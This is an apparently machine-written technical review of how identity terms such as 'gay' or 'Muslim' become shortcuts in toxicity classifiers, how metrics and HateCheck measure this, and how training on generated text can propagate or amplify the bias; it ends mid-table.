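# Identity terms as shortcuts in toxicity classifiers, and the effect of training on generated text

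## Toxicity classifiers, identity terms and how over-reliance is measured

A toxicity classifier is a model that predicts whether text is toxic, offensive or hateful. Websites use these models to remove comments or queue them for moderators. Many of the models wrongly give text a higher toxicity score when it contains an identity term, a neutral word for a social group or its members, such as "gay", "Jewish" or "woman". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reported a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely.

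When a platform deletes posts because of such scores, the first people to lose posts are those who write about the group, many of whom belong to it. Marginalised users have complained that platforms removed their posts discussing hate speech but left the hate speech itself online, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) lists among the harms of over-moderation. Shukla, Chong and colleagues found in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) that the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower. Queer participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) discussed image moderation, but the consequences they described also apply to text. Creators censor themselves in advance, risk their income and cannot find out what triggered a removal, and people whose main community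 is online may become isolated.

Toxicity scores also affect what language models learn. Perspective is a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google incubator, and researchers have tested it more than most such services. Its engineering manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful training data. Such a filter can discard harmless text about gay people along with the abuse. Perspective closes after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

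### From labelled text to a decision

Training starts with gold data, which consists of human-written examples with human labels. The meaning of the labels varies between datasets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) treats "offensive" and "abusive" as umbrella terms, with "offensive" the broader because abuse implies intent. Hate speech falls within both categories and attacks a group, or a person as a member of that group, over an aspect of identity such as religion or sexual orientation.

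Training adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. A false positive is a harmless text that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a toxic text that scores below it. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that the classifier flags.

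Raising the threshold spares harmless posts but lets more abuse through, which may also harm the same groups. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants judged identical comments, and the predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 0.31 for everyone else, a small difference. A remedy that only makes the classifier more lenient therefore would not clearly benefit these groups.

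The damage also depends on how a site uses the score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagined a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others on such a site.

### Over-reliance and legitimate use

A classifier over-relies on identity terms when its toxicity score rises because such a term is present, whatever the text says about the group. It typically errs by flagging benign identity mentions, which are harmless texts that contain an identity term.

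A classifier that ignored identity terms altogether would also be wrong, at least for hate speech, which by definition concerns a group. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) compare "I hate women", which is hate speech, with "I hate oranges", which is not. The word "women" should therefore be necessary for the hateful label, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

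Their method scores how necessary and how sufficient a word is for the hateful label. To estimate necessity, it replaces the word, alone or together with other words, and records how often the label disappears. To estimate sufficiency, it keeps the word, replaces other parts of the sentence with text from a language model trained on neutral posts, and records how often the label remains. For one of their classifiers, a BERT language model trained on tweets labelled for hate, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" 0.29. This classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women. Five of their six classifiers had a large gap of this kind between the two groups. Over-reliance therefore depends on both the classifier and the term, and an average over all groups can hide it.

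Changing the identity term can also change what a sentence means. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is a common insult online, while "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier isn't wrong to score the two sentences differently.

### Generated training data, propagation and amplification

Generation-based augmentation adds synthetic data (training examples written or rewritten by a language model) to gold data before a classifier is trained on it. *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train a first classifier on the gold data. They fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the same data and use it to produce new offensive and harmless texts, each with an intended label. In a step called classifier filtering, they keep only the texts whose intended label matches the first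 classifier's prediction. They then add these texts to the gold data and train a new classifier on the mixture.

The main reason for the effort is that harmful posts are rare. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe. At that rate, a team would have to read about 37,000 posts to collect 1,000 unsafe ones. Casula and Tonelli note in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025) that some kinds of hate, such as ableism and ageism, barely appear in existing datasets.

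Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?*, give reasons for using generated text besides increasing the amount of data. Reading abuse for long periods harms annotators, privacy law and platform rules restrict the sharing of real posts, and hateful posts tend to disappear from the web, leaving published datasets incomplete. They had a language model rewrite tweets and asked an annotator to trace the originals with a search engine. The annotator found 60 to 62% of the posts that were still online when using the original wording, and none when using the rewritten wording.

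Synthetic data can carry over the link between identity terms and the toxic label. Suppose 100 gold posts contain the word "gay" and 60 of them are labelled toxic. If the generator writes another 100 posts containing the word and 60 of those are labelled toxic, the link has passed into the new data at the same strength, which is called propagation. If 90 of the new posts are labelled toxic, the toxic share of the combined posts rises from 60% to 75% (150 of 200), which is amplification in the data.

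Amplification in the classifier means that a classifier trained on the augmented set relies on the identity term more than one trained on gold data alone. It can occur without amplification in the data, and vice versa. A classifier may find better evidence in the rest of the sentence and ignore a stronger link between the term and the label. It may also rely more on a term even when the proportions in the data have not changed, because it was trained on the same few examples many times. A careful experiment therefore includes oversampling, which repeats gold examples until the training set is as large as the augmented one. If a change appears with both oversampling and augmentation, generated text is not needed to explain it.

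### Measuring the link in the data

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. For a term t and a class c, such as the hateful or toxic class,

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / ( p(t) · p(c) ) ]

where p(t, c) is the share of posts that have both the word and the label, and p(t) and p(c) are the shares that have each. Take a corpus of 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them toxic, with "gay" in 100 posts and 60 of those toxic. Then p(t, c) is 0.006, and the product of 0.01 and 0.2 is 0.002. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm to base 2 is 1.58. If the generator contributes another 10,000 posts with the same share of toxic ones, and 90 of its 100 posts about gay people are toxic, PMI rises to 1.91.

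PMI depends on the overall share of toxic posts because it compares the toxic share among posts with the term to the toxic share of the whole corpus. If half of all posts were toxic, the same 60 out of 100 would give a PMI of only 0.26. Before-and-after comparisons therefore need a constant class balance. Casula and Tonelli maintained one in their 2023 experiment by keeping each label at half of the data throughout.

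Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, used PMI to rank words and word fragments by their association with hate speech on four platforms. They set negative values to zero because such values are unreliable in small corpora. As a result, every term that leans towards harmless text scores zero, and PMI in this form cannot detect a term's shift from "mostly harmless" to "neutral".

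An insult for a minority and a neutral name for it can both have a high PMI, but only the neutral name is a false clue, which Ramponi and Tonelli call a spurious artifact. To separate the two, they had two annotators sort the 200 top-ranking items. The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 after.

### Measuring the classifier

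The most direct measure is the false positive rate for each term: of the harmless texts that contain "gay", how many does the classifier flag? Dixon and colleagues condensed these rates into one number, the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPR_t is the rate on texts that contain term t, and the sum runs over all terms. If three terms appear in equally many harmless sentences and have false positive rates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the overall rate is 0.15 and FPED is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. The same kind of sum exists for false negatives. FPED grows with the number of terms, so two values can be compared only if they use the same list of terms. It also falls to zero if the classifier flags every harmless sentence about every group, so a low FPED is a good result only if the individual rates are low too.

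Both the rates and their sum depend on the threshold, and different sites choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoided the choice by building on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a random harmless text gets a lower score than a random toxic one, so 1.0 means perfect ordering. Write N_g and T_g for the harmless and toxic texts that mention a group g, and N and T for the harmless and toxic texts in the rest of the data, the background. The three measures differ only in which texts they compare:

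- Subgroup AUC = AUC(N_g + T_g). It is low if the classifier cannot tell harmless from toxic within texts about the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) = AUC(T + N_g). It is low if harmless texts about the group score higher than toxic texts about other things, which leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) = AUC(N + T_g). It is low if toxic texts about the group score lower than harmless texts elsewhere, which leads to false negatives.

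An invented example shows why one AUC is not enough. Harmless texts about a group score 0.60 and 0.70, and toxic ones score 0.90 and 0.95. In the background data, harmless texts score 0.10 and 0.20, and toxic ones score 0.65 and 0.80. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1.0, but BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of four pairs a harmless text about the group (0.70) outranks a toxic background text (0.65). Over-reliance usually takes this form, so BPSN AUC is the most relevant of the three. It still does not detect a shift too small to change any ordering. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues propose the average equality gap, which compares harmless texts about the group with other harmless texts (or toxic with toxic). It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal.

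These measures compare different texts, and texts about different groups may differ in more than the term. A counterfactual pair removes that difference: two texts that are identical except for one edited element, which may be the identity term or the words that make a text hateful. Garg and colleagues edited the identity term and took the mean change in score:

gap(x) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the classifier's score, x the original text and x′ runs over the versions with another identity term. Their baseline classifier scored "Some people are" followed by "gay" at 0.98, "Muslim" at 0.46, "Jewish" at 0.28, "Christian" at 0.04 and "straight" at 0.02. For the first sentence the differences from the other four are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap over these swaps is 0.78. Over short non-toxic comments from a real forum the same classifier's average gap was much smaller, 0.14.

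The gap on toxic comments from the forum was 0.24, but that figure is harder to interpret. Some of those comments are toxic because of the group they name, so their scores should change when the identity term is swapped. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on non-toxic comments. Like FPED, the gap does not detect a classifier that scores all groups equally high.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based *HateCheck*, a set of short English test sentences, on the other kind of counterfactual pair, which keeps the group and changes the hateful words. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees, most of whom had been targets of online hate, at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on the problem. From 59 abilities a classifier should have, they kept the 29 for which they could write unambiguous sentences. Each ability has its own test,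 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. The harmless sentences are as close as possible to hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants".

Most sentences come from templates in which the group's name is filled in with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, with near-perfect agreement. The team then discarded every sentence on which fewer than four of the five had confirmed the intended label, along with all others from the same templates. The final set has 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful.

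Six of the tests of harmless text are relevant to over-reliance. The table lists them alongside one test of plain hate. It shows the share of correct answers that Röttger and colleagues recorded in their first trials, between late 2020 and early 2021, for a BERT classifier trained on hate speech from Twitter and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Test | Example | Sentences | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
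|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | "I hate immigrants." | 140 | 88.6% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neutral identity statement | "I live with two [group]." | 126 | 20.6% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive identity statement | "I love immigrants." | 189 | 21.7% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 133 | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Reclaimed slur | friendly use of a slur within the group | 81 | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
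| Counter-speech that quotes hate | an insult in quotation marks, with a rebuke | 173 | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 141 | 29.1% | 18.4% | 79.4% |

SiftNinja made no errors on the identity statements, but this means little because it flagged almost nothing and caught only 9% of all hateful sentences. Results on the harmless tests therefore need to be read alongside results on the hateful ones. Errors on neutral and positive statements point fairly directly to the identity term, because these statements contain no hostile wording. Negated hate and counter-speech do contain hostile wording, so the cause of an error is less clear. Perspective accepted 84.1% of the neutral statements but only 3.8% of the negated ones, which suggests that phrases such as "deserves to die" caused many of the errors. Reclaimed slurs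 are not identity terms, though errors on them often silence the same people.

Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers could repair such weaknesses by adding training examples modelled on the tests a classifier fails. The training-data counterpart of their harmless test sentences is the contrastive benign example, a non-offensive example about a group that also appears in offensive examples. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later adapted the tests to ten languages and dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

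Template sentences are clear but less realistic than real posts. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, have no surrounding conversation and use little platform-specific slang. Each group has 18 neutral and 27 positive statements, so a single sentence changes a group's combined score on the two tests by more than two percentage points. More than two thirds of the set is hateful, whereas annotators judged only 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe, so overall accuracy on HateCheck cannot predict how many posts a platform would wrongly remove. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result only rules out one particular weakness. A classifier trained on many sentences of the form "I love [group]" may pass the positive test and still flag a longer, messier post about the same group.

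Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the AUC measures on real comments. Borkan and colleagues released nearly two million human-labelled comments for this purpose, 450,000 of them also labelled with the identities they mention. But the toxicity labels come from raters, so if raters mistook a mention of a group for abuse, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

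## Theory: how word counts become a shortcut and how generated text can change them

A classifier can over-rely on an identity term just by counting words. This is easy to see in Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classification methods, because its weights come directly from the word counts in the training data.

### The weight of a word

Naive Bayes starts from the odds that any post is toxic. It multiplies them by a ratio: how probable this particular post would be among toxic posts, divided by how probable it would be among benign ones. The probability of a whole post is hard to estimate, so the method assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class and multiplies their separate probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

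log [ P(toxic | post) / P(benign | post) ] = log [ P(toxic) / P(benign) ] + Σ log [ P(w | toxic) / P(w | benign) ]

P(w | toxic) is the share of toxic posts that contain the word w, P(w | benign) is the same share for benign posts, and the sum runs over the words in the post. (A complete version adds a correction for absent words, which is small when the words are rare.) Every word therefore has a fixed weight:

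weight(w) = log [ P(w | toxic) / P(w | benign) ]

The weight is zero for a word equally common in both classes and positive for one more common in toxic posts. It equals the word's PMI with the toxic class minus its PMI with the benign class. Unlike PMI, it does not depend on the share of toxic posts in the corpus.

If 8% of toxic posts and 2% of benign posts contain "gay", the ratio is 4:1 and the word's weight is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If the two classes are equally large and the other words in a new post, such as "My brother is gay", all have zero weight, the classifier puts the odds that the post is toxic at 4:1 and gives it a toxicity score of 0.80.

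The independence assumption strengthens the shortcut. If the term often appears next to an insult, naive Bayes counts both words in full, although they are largely the same evidence. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can give most of the weight to the insult. The term then keeps a weight only if it still helps predict the label after the other words are taken into account. It helps more when toxic posts contain no obvious insults.

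### Why a neural classifier uses the same clue

A neural network can use the context around each word, so it could learn to treat "gay" differently in a threat and in a family story. Whether it does depends on what lowers its average loss. The usual loss for one post is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label.

If 50 posts contain the term and 40 of them are toxic, a model that can't yet make sense of the rest of the text will score them all about the same. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per post. A score of 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22 for each toxic post and raises it to 1.61 for each benign one, so the average falls to 0.50. Training therefore pushes up the scores of all 50 posts, including the ten benign ones. This pressure eases only when the model finds something else in the text that separates the benign posts from the toxic ones.

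Researchers call such a habit a shortcut. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) adopts an earlier review's definition of a shortcut as a model basing its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper studies a puzzle in which the shortcut is relevant information used in the wrong way. Identity terms are similar because they are necessary but not sufficient for the hateful label.

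Networks also tend to learn simple clues before complex ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which this happens. Each of their examples has a core feature, which is related to the true label, and a spurious feature, which merely tends to accompany it. Write β_c and β_s for the strengths of the two features and α for the share of examples in which the spurious one agrees with the label. If

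β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

then early in training the model leans towards the correct label where the spurious feature agrees with it, and towards the wrong label where it does not. Their illustration uses photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

The proof covers a simplified model of training and assumes that the spurious feature agrees with the label in most examples of each class. A single identity term violates this assumption because most toxic posts do not contain it. The theorem helps explain why a simple feature can dominate early in training, but it does not predict how much weight a classifier will give to "gay".

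In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a stricter standard, under which no single word should carry information about the label in tasks that require an understanding of language. With two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. By this standard, a toxicity classifier should not rely on an insult either, since people quote insults to object to them. A moderation team might tolerate that shortcut, but the case against relying on a neutral group name is much stronger.

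Gardner and colleagues also showed that neural models learn weak links between words and labels. They gave single words as input to two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Words with strong statistical evidence of a link to a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 2.2 to 14.7 percentage points, compared with words with little such evidence. Many of the linked words, such as "for" and "to", were very common and only slightly skewed toward one label.

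### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A gold dataset has 500 toxic and 500 benign posts. An identity term occurs in 40 of the toxic posts and 10 of the benign ones, a ratio of 4:1. A team adds 1,000 synthetic posts to each class, and the outcome depends on how the generator uses the term:

- (a) A faithful generator uses the term as often as the gold data does, in 8% of toxic and 2% of benign posts.
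- (b) A skewed generator uses it in 12% of toxic and 1% of benign posts.
- (c) An even-handed generator uses it in 12% of both classes.
- (d) The generator is as in (c), but classifier filtering rejects 90 of the 120 benign posts with the term, and benign posts without the term replace them.

| Training data | Toxic posts with the term | Benign posts with the term | Ratio | Ratio after adding 10 to each count |
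|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold data alone | 40 | 10 | 4:1 | 2.5:1 |
| Three copies of each gold post | 120 | 30 | 4:1 | 3.25:1 |
| (a) Faithful generator | 120 | 30 | 4:1 | 3.25:1 |
| (b) Skewed generator | 160 | 20 | 8:1 | 5.7:1 |
| (c) Even-handed generator | 160 | 130 | 1.2:1 | 1.2:1 |
| (d) Even-handed generator with filtering | 160 | 40 | 4:1 | 3.4:1 |

Case (a) is propagation, but the classifier may still come to rely on the term more. Naive Bayes usually adds a constant to every count (smoothing), because a word that occurs once in toxic posts and never in benign ones would otherwise get an infinite weight. With a constant of 10, augmentation raises the ratio behind the weight from 50:20 (2.5) in the gold data to 130:40 (3.25). The weight rises from 0.92 to 1.18 because the constant matters less when counts are larger. Three copies of each gold post have the same effect, so repetition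 alone can increase reliance on the term. Neural classifiers have no such constant, but limits on training time and penalties on large weights limit reliance on rare clues in a similar way.

A significance test reacts to size too. Gardner and colleagues check whether a word's link to a label is stronger than chance would explain, with the statistic

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of posts with the word and p is the share of them that have the label. For the gold data p is 0.8 and n is 50, so z is 4.2. In case (a) p stays at 0.8, n rises to 150 and z reaches 7.3. One of their analyses covered a vocabulary of 28,000 words, which put the threshold just under 5. By that threshold, the same 4:1 link would go undetected before augmentation and count as significant afterwards. But the test assumes independent posts, and copies or imitations of the same 50 posts add no new evidence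 about how people write.

Generated text can also weaken the link, as in case (c). *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tested a similar idea on medical images. The researchers created a strong correlation between patients' sex and a medical condition, trained image generators on the skewed data and used them to produce images in the opposite proportions. Adding these images improved a classifier's results on the original, unskewed test set at every level of bias they tried. For text, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) targeted two-word phrases that strongly predicted how one sentence relates to another. A language model made small edits to examples containing these phrases to change the correct label, so that each phrase appeared about equally often with conflicting labels.

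Balanced counts do not guarantee a fair classifier. In case (c), 120 of the 130 benign posts with the term come from the generator. If generated posts have a recognisable style, a neural classifier may learn that the term is harmless in that style but still treat it as a sign of toxicity in posts written by people.

Filtering in case (d) undoes almost everything the even-handed generator achieved. Gardner and colleagues describe biased data collection with a formula that fits this case. Start with a source in which a word is equally common in both classes, and discard each benign example that contains it with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the word, the toxic share is

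P(toxic | w) = 1 / (2 − r)

Rejecting 90 of the 120 benign mentions gives r = 0.75 and a toxic share of 0.8, which is a toxic-to-benign ratio of 4:1. In the combined data the ratio is 160 / (130 − 120r), so any rejection rate above 0.75 makes the link stronger than in the gold data.

Such rates are plausible, since the BERT classifier in the HateCheck trials wrongly flagged 79% of neutral identity statements. A filter with that error rate would leave 25 of the 120 benign mentions, and the combined ratio would be 4.6:1. The error rate could be quite different for longer and more varied synthetic posts. The filter also drops toxic posts that the first classifier fails to recognise, and a classifier that over-relies on the term is less likely to miss toxic posts that contain it.

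### Five routes to stronger reliance

Augmentation can increase a classifier's reliance on an identity term through pre-training, imitation, safety training, filtering or repetition. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

Modern generators learn from vast amounts of web text, so they may already link a group with hostility before they are given any gold data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with several leading models in which the synthetic abuse often reflected the models' own biases. Researchers can check for this source of bias by having a generator write both classes without any gold examples and counting the identity terms in each. A skew in those counts cannot come from the gold data.

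It is harder to tell whether a skew of this kind amounts to amplification. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out that the word only makes sense relative to a baseline, and that some studies compare a model's output with real-world statistics instead of its training data. They cite a study that compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training set and found that much of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from a mismatch between the detailed captions used in training and the short, gender-neutral prompts used in the test. A fair test of a text generator would likewise compare posts written under similar instructions.

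Imitation of skewed gold data can produce case (a) or case (b). According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so a model trained on their output can end up with an exaggerated version of the original bias. In the worked example, the most common kind of post with the term is toxic. Researchers can test for imitation by strengthening or weakening the link between the term and toxicity in the gold data while changing nothing else. If the generator is imitating the gold data, the link in the generated posts should change in the same direction.

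How outputs are sampled from the generator also matters. Roos and colleagues changed only the sampling settings of trained image generators, and this could raise or lower the bias of the images. A text experiment that reports a single setting may therefore be weak evidence about the generator in general.

Safety training could accidentally strengthen the link between the neutral term and the toxic label. Suppose another 30 toxic posts in the gold data use a slur instead of the neutral term. If a generator rewrites all the gold posts and replaces those slurs with the neutral term, the rewritten posts contain it in 70 toxic and 10 benign cases. Together with the originals, the counts are 110 and 20, or 5.5:1. Kath and colleagues report that language models often censor toxic expressions when asked to explain a text, and that some refuse to write certain kinds of abuse. Neither finding shows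 that models replace slurs with neutral names. Researchers could test this by counting slurs and neutral names in each post before and after rewriting, and by repeating the test with a version of the same model that has had no safety training. They would also need people to check whether the softened posts still deserve the toxic label, because any that don't would add benign identity mentions marked as toxic to the training set.

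The effect of filtering is the easiest to isolate. Researchers can generate one pool of posts, compare the identity terms in the posts that the filter keeps and rejects, and train one classifier on the full pool and another on the filtered pool. Human labels for the rejected posts would show how many were harmless.

Repetition differs from the other four because it leaves the ratio in the data unchanged and affects only the classifier. Comparing augmentation with oversampling reveals its effect. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) makes such a comparison on Jigsaw, a dataset with strong correlations between sensitive attributes and labels. One version of the training data adds four copies of each example that a first classifier got wrong, and the other adds eight generated examples for each. Because the two remedies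 add different amounts of data, the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of generation from that of repetition.

Several routes can operate at once and partly cancel out. In case (d), the final ratio is the same as in the gold data only because filtering offsets the generator's effect. Measuring only the finished training set would show no change and miss both effects.

### Models trained on model output

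Research on feedback loops covers models trained on the output of earlier models, usually over many rounds. Augmentation for a toxicity classifier normally takes a single round, and the gold data stays in the training set.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, begin with n₀ examples labelled by people. In every later round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Bias here means some average property of the labels, such as the share of images tagged as female. The central quantity is δ, the most by which the bias of a model's predictions can differ from that of its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the model's bias never moves further from the original human level than

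δ (m + k) / m

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it labels half. It is infinite if people add nothing after the start, but the limit for the first round is still finite:

(1 + k / n₁) δ

where n₁ is the size of the dataset after that round. In the worked example k is 2,000 and n₁ is 3,000, so the limit rises from δ to 1.67δ. As k is always smaller than n₁, a single round keeps the limit below 2δ.

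The size of δ depends on how a model turns probabilities into output. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers who could equally well be doctors or nurses, two thirds of them labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the more probable label will label everyone "nurse", while one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability will keep the share of "nurse" labels at two thirds. Similarly, text can be generated by searching for the most probable continuation or by sampling from the probable ones.

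Their experiments show how much the starting error matters. In an image dataset where half of the pictures were dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. A second dataset had activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. Most of the amplification there happened before any model output entered the training data. The first model, trained only on human labels, predicted "female" 90% of the time, and 16 rounds with 80% model-labelled data raised this to 97%.

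In a third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences from a dataset in which 23% of the text was toxic. The toxic share of its output began at 14.5% and was the same after 13 rounds of sampling. When the model instead searched for the most probable completion, the share fell to 11.5%. Searching also raised the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem's limit. With sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Feedback can thus weaken one property of the data while strengthening another.

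The theorem assumes that inputs always come from the same human source and that the model supplies only the labels. This is true when a team uses a classifier to label real posts, but not in generation-based augmentation, where the generator also produces the posts and so determines how often they mention each group. The limit of 1.67δ therefore does not cover cases (b) and (c).

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) used models to generate the inputs as well. The inputs were images of digits and faces, which classifiers labeled and assigned to groups. When each classifier trained on its predecessor's labels, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. When each generator also trained on its predecessor's images, the output became useless for training a classifier after 15 generations on one set of digits, after 5 on the other, and after 1 to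 5 on faces. In one face dataset, the minority group disappeared from the output. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably.

Most of these results concern long chains without gold data, which is not how people build toxicity classifiers, but one applies to a first round. On the same dataset of faces, the first generator distorted the balance between the classes so badly that classifiers trained on its pictures performed close to chance. The category that came to dominate the output was hard to predict and varied between datasets.

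In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 professional biographies and asked it to choose between two professions for each person in a test set. They measured the gender gap as the root mean square, across professions, of the difference in accuracy between men and women. After training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points. After one round on synthetic biographies, it was between 15.8 and 17.5, depending on how they generated the text and whether training started afresh. To control for repetition, they also trained the model for four more rounds on the human text alone, and the gap stayed between 11.3 and 12.6.

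Repetition therefore does not explain the increase, though much of it may be noise. In one of the four set-ups, the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 and then rose to 18.3 in successive rounds, a swing as large as the first-round effect. In each set-up, a single profession accounted for about half of the net increase in the squared differences (attorneys in three, models in the fourth). The synthetic biographies also replaced the human ones in each round, whereas augmentation keeps the gold data.

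*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a single round of augmentation. Li and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real data and text it had generated, with generated text making up 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the total. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at assigning professions to biographies rose for men and fell for women. Recommended salaries rose for both, but more for men. In most conditions, the model had been instructed to produce biased text, so these results show what biased data can do, not how often ordinary generation produces it. However, a neutral condition without such instructions led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

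In the neutral condition, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, yet the accuracy gap widened in favour of men, so counts alone do not reliably predict a classifier's behaviour. Li and colleagues also found that generated and real texts mostly occupied different regions of the model's internal representation, so extra generated examples about a group may not teach a model much about real texts on that group. Replacing group words with a blank helped mainly when only 5% of the data was generated, which suggests that larger amounts of generated text also carry the bias in words that don't name a group.

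GPT-4o-mini shifted the opposite way. After generated text replaced half of 89,600 real biographies, the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose women more often for jobs. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training for fairness caused this. Repeated rounds of training Llama, with synthetic data from the neutral condition making up half of each round's data, widened the pay gap further and eventually lowered accuracy for both men and women.

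Li and colleagues also tested abuse detection on data from four cultures. Biased synthetic data lowered scores on tasks such as detecting misogyny and homophobia. On other tasks, including hate speech detection, a 10 or 20% share of it tended to raise scores. The scores were macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes. Macro-F1 can improve even when a classifier flags more harmless posts about one group.

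## Corpus counts and probes: where the link comes from in human-written data

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a collection of 3,438 posts in which the word "Jew" occurs 256 times, almost 80% of them in abusive posts. That is close to the 4:1 ratio in the worked example, but the word is a much stronger clue here because only 14.3% of all posts are abusive, whereas the two classes in the worked example were equally large. If each mention is in a separate post, the word is roughly 24 times as common in abusive posts as in the rest. Naive Bayes would give it a weight of about 3.2, compared with 1.39 for a ratio of 4:1.

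### How posts enter a dataset

Wiegand and colleagues trace such figures mainly to how researchers collect posts. They cite an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Some teams therefore start from a random sample and add to it, for instance with posts by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. Wiegand and colleagues call this boosted random sampling. Other teams use biased sampling, in which they search for words or pick Facebook pages that they expect to attract abuse.

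They compared three datasets of each kind by reducing all labels to "abusive" or "not abusive" and training the same simple classifier, FastText, on each. Most of the datasets are known by their first author's name.

| Dataset | Sampling | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts with a known abusive word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
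| Razavi | boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | biased | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
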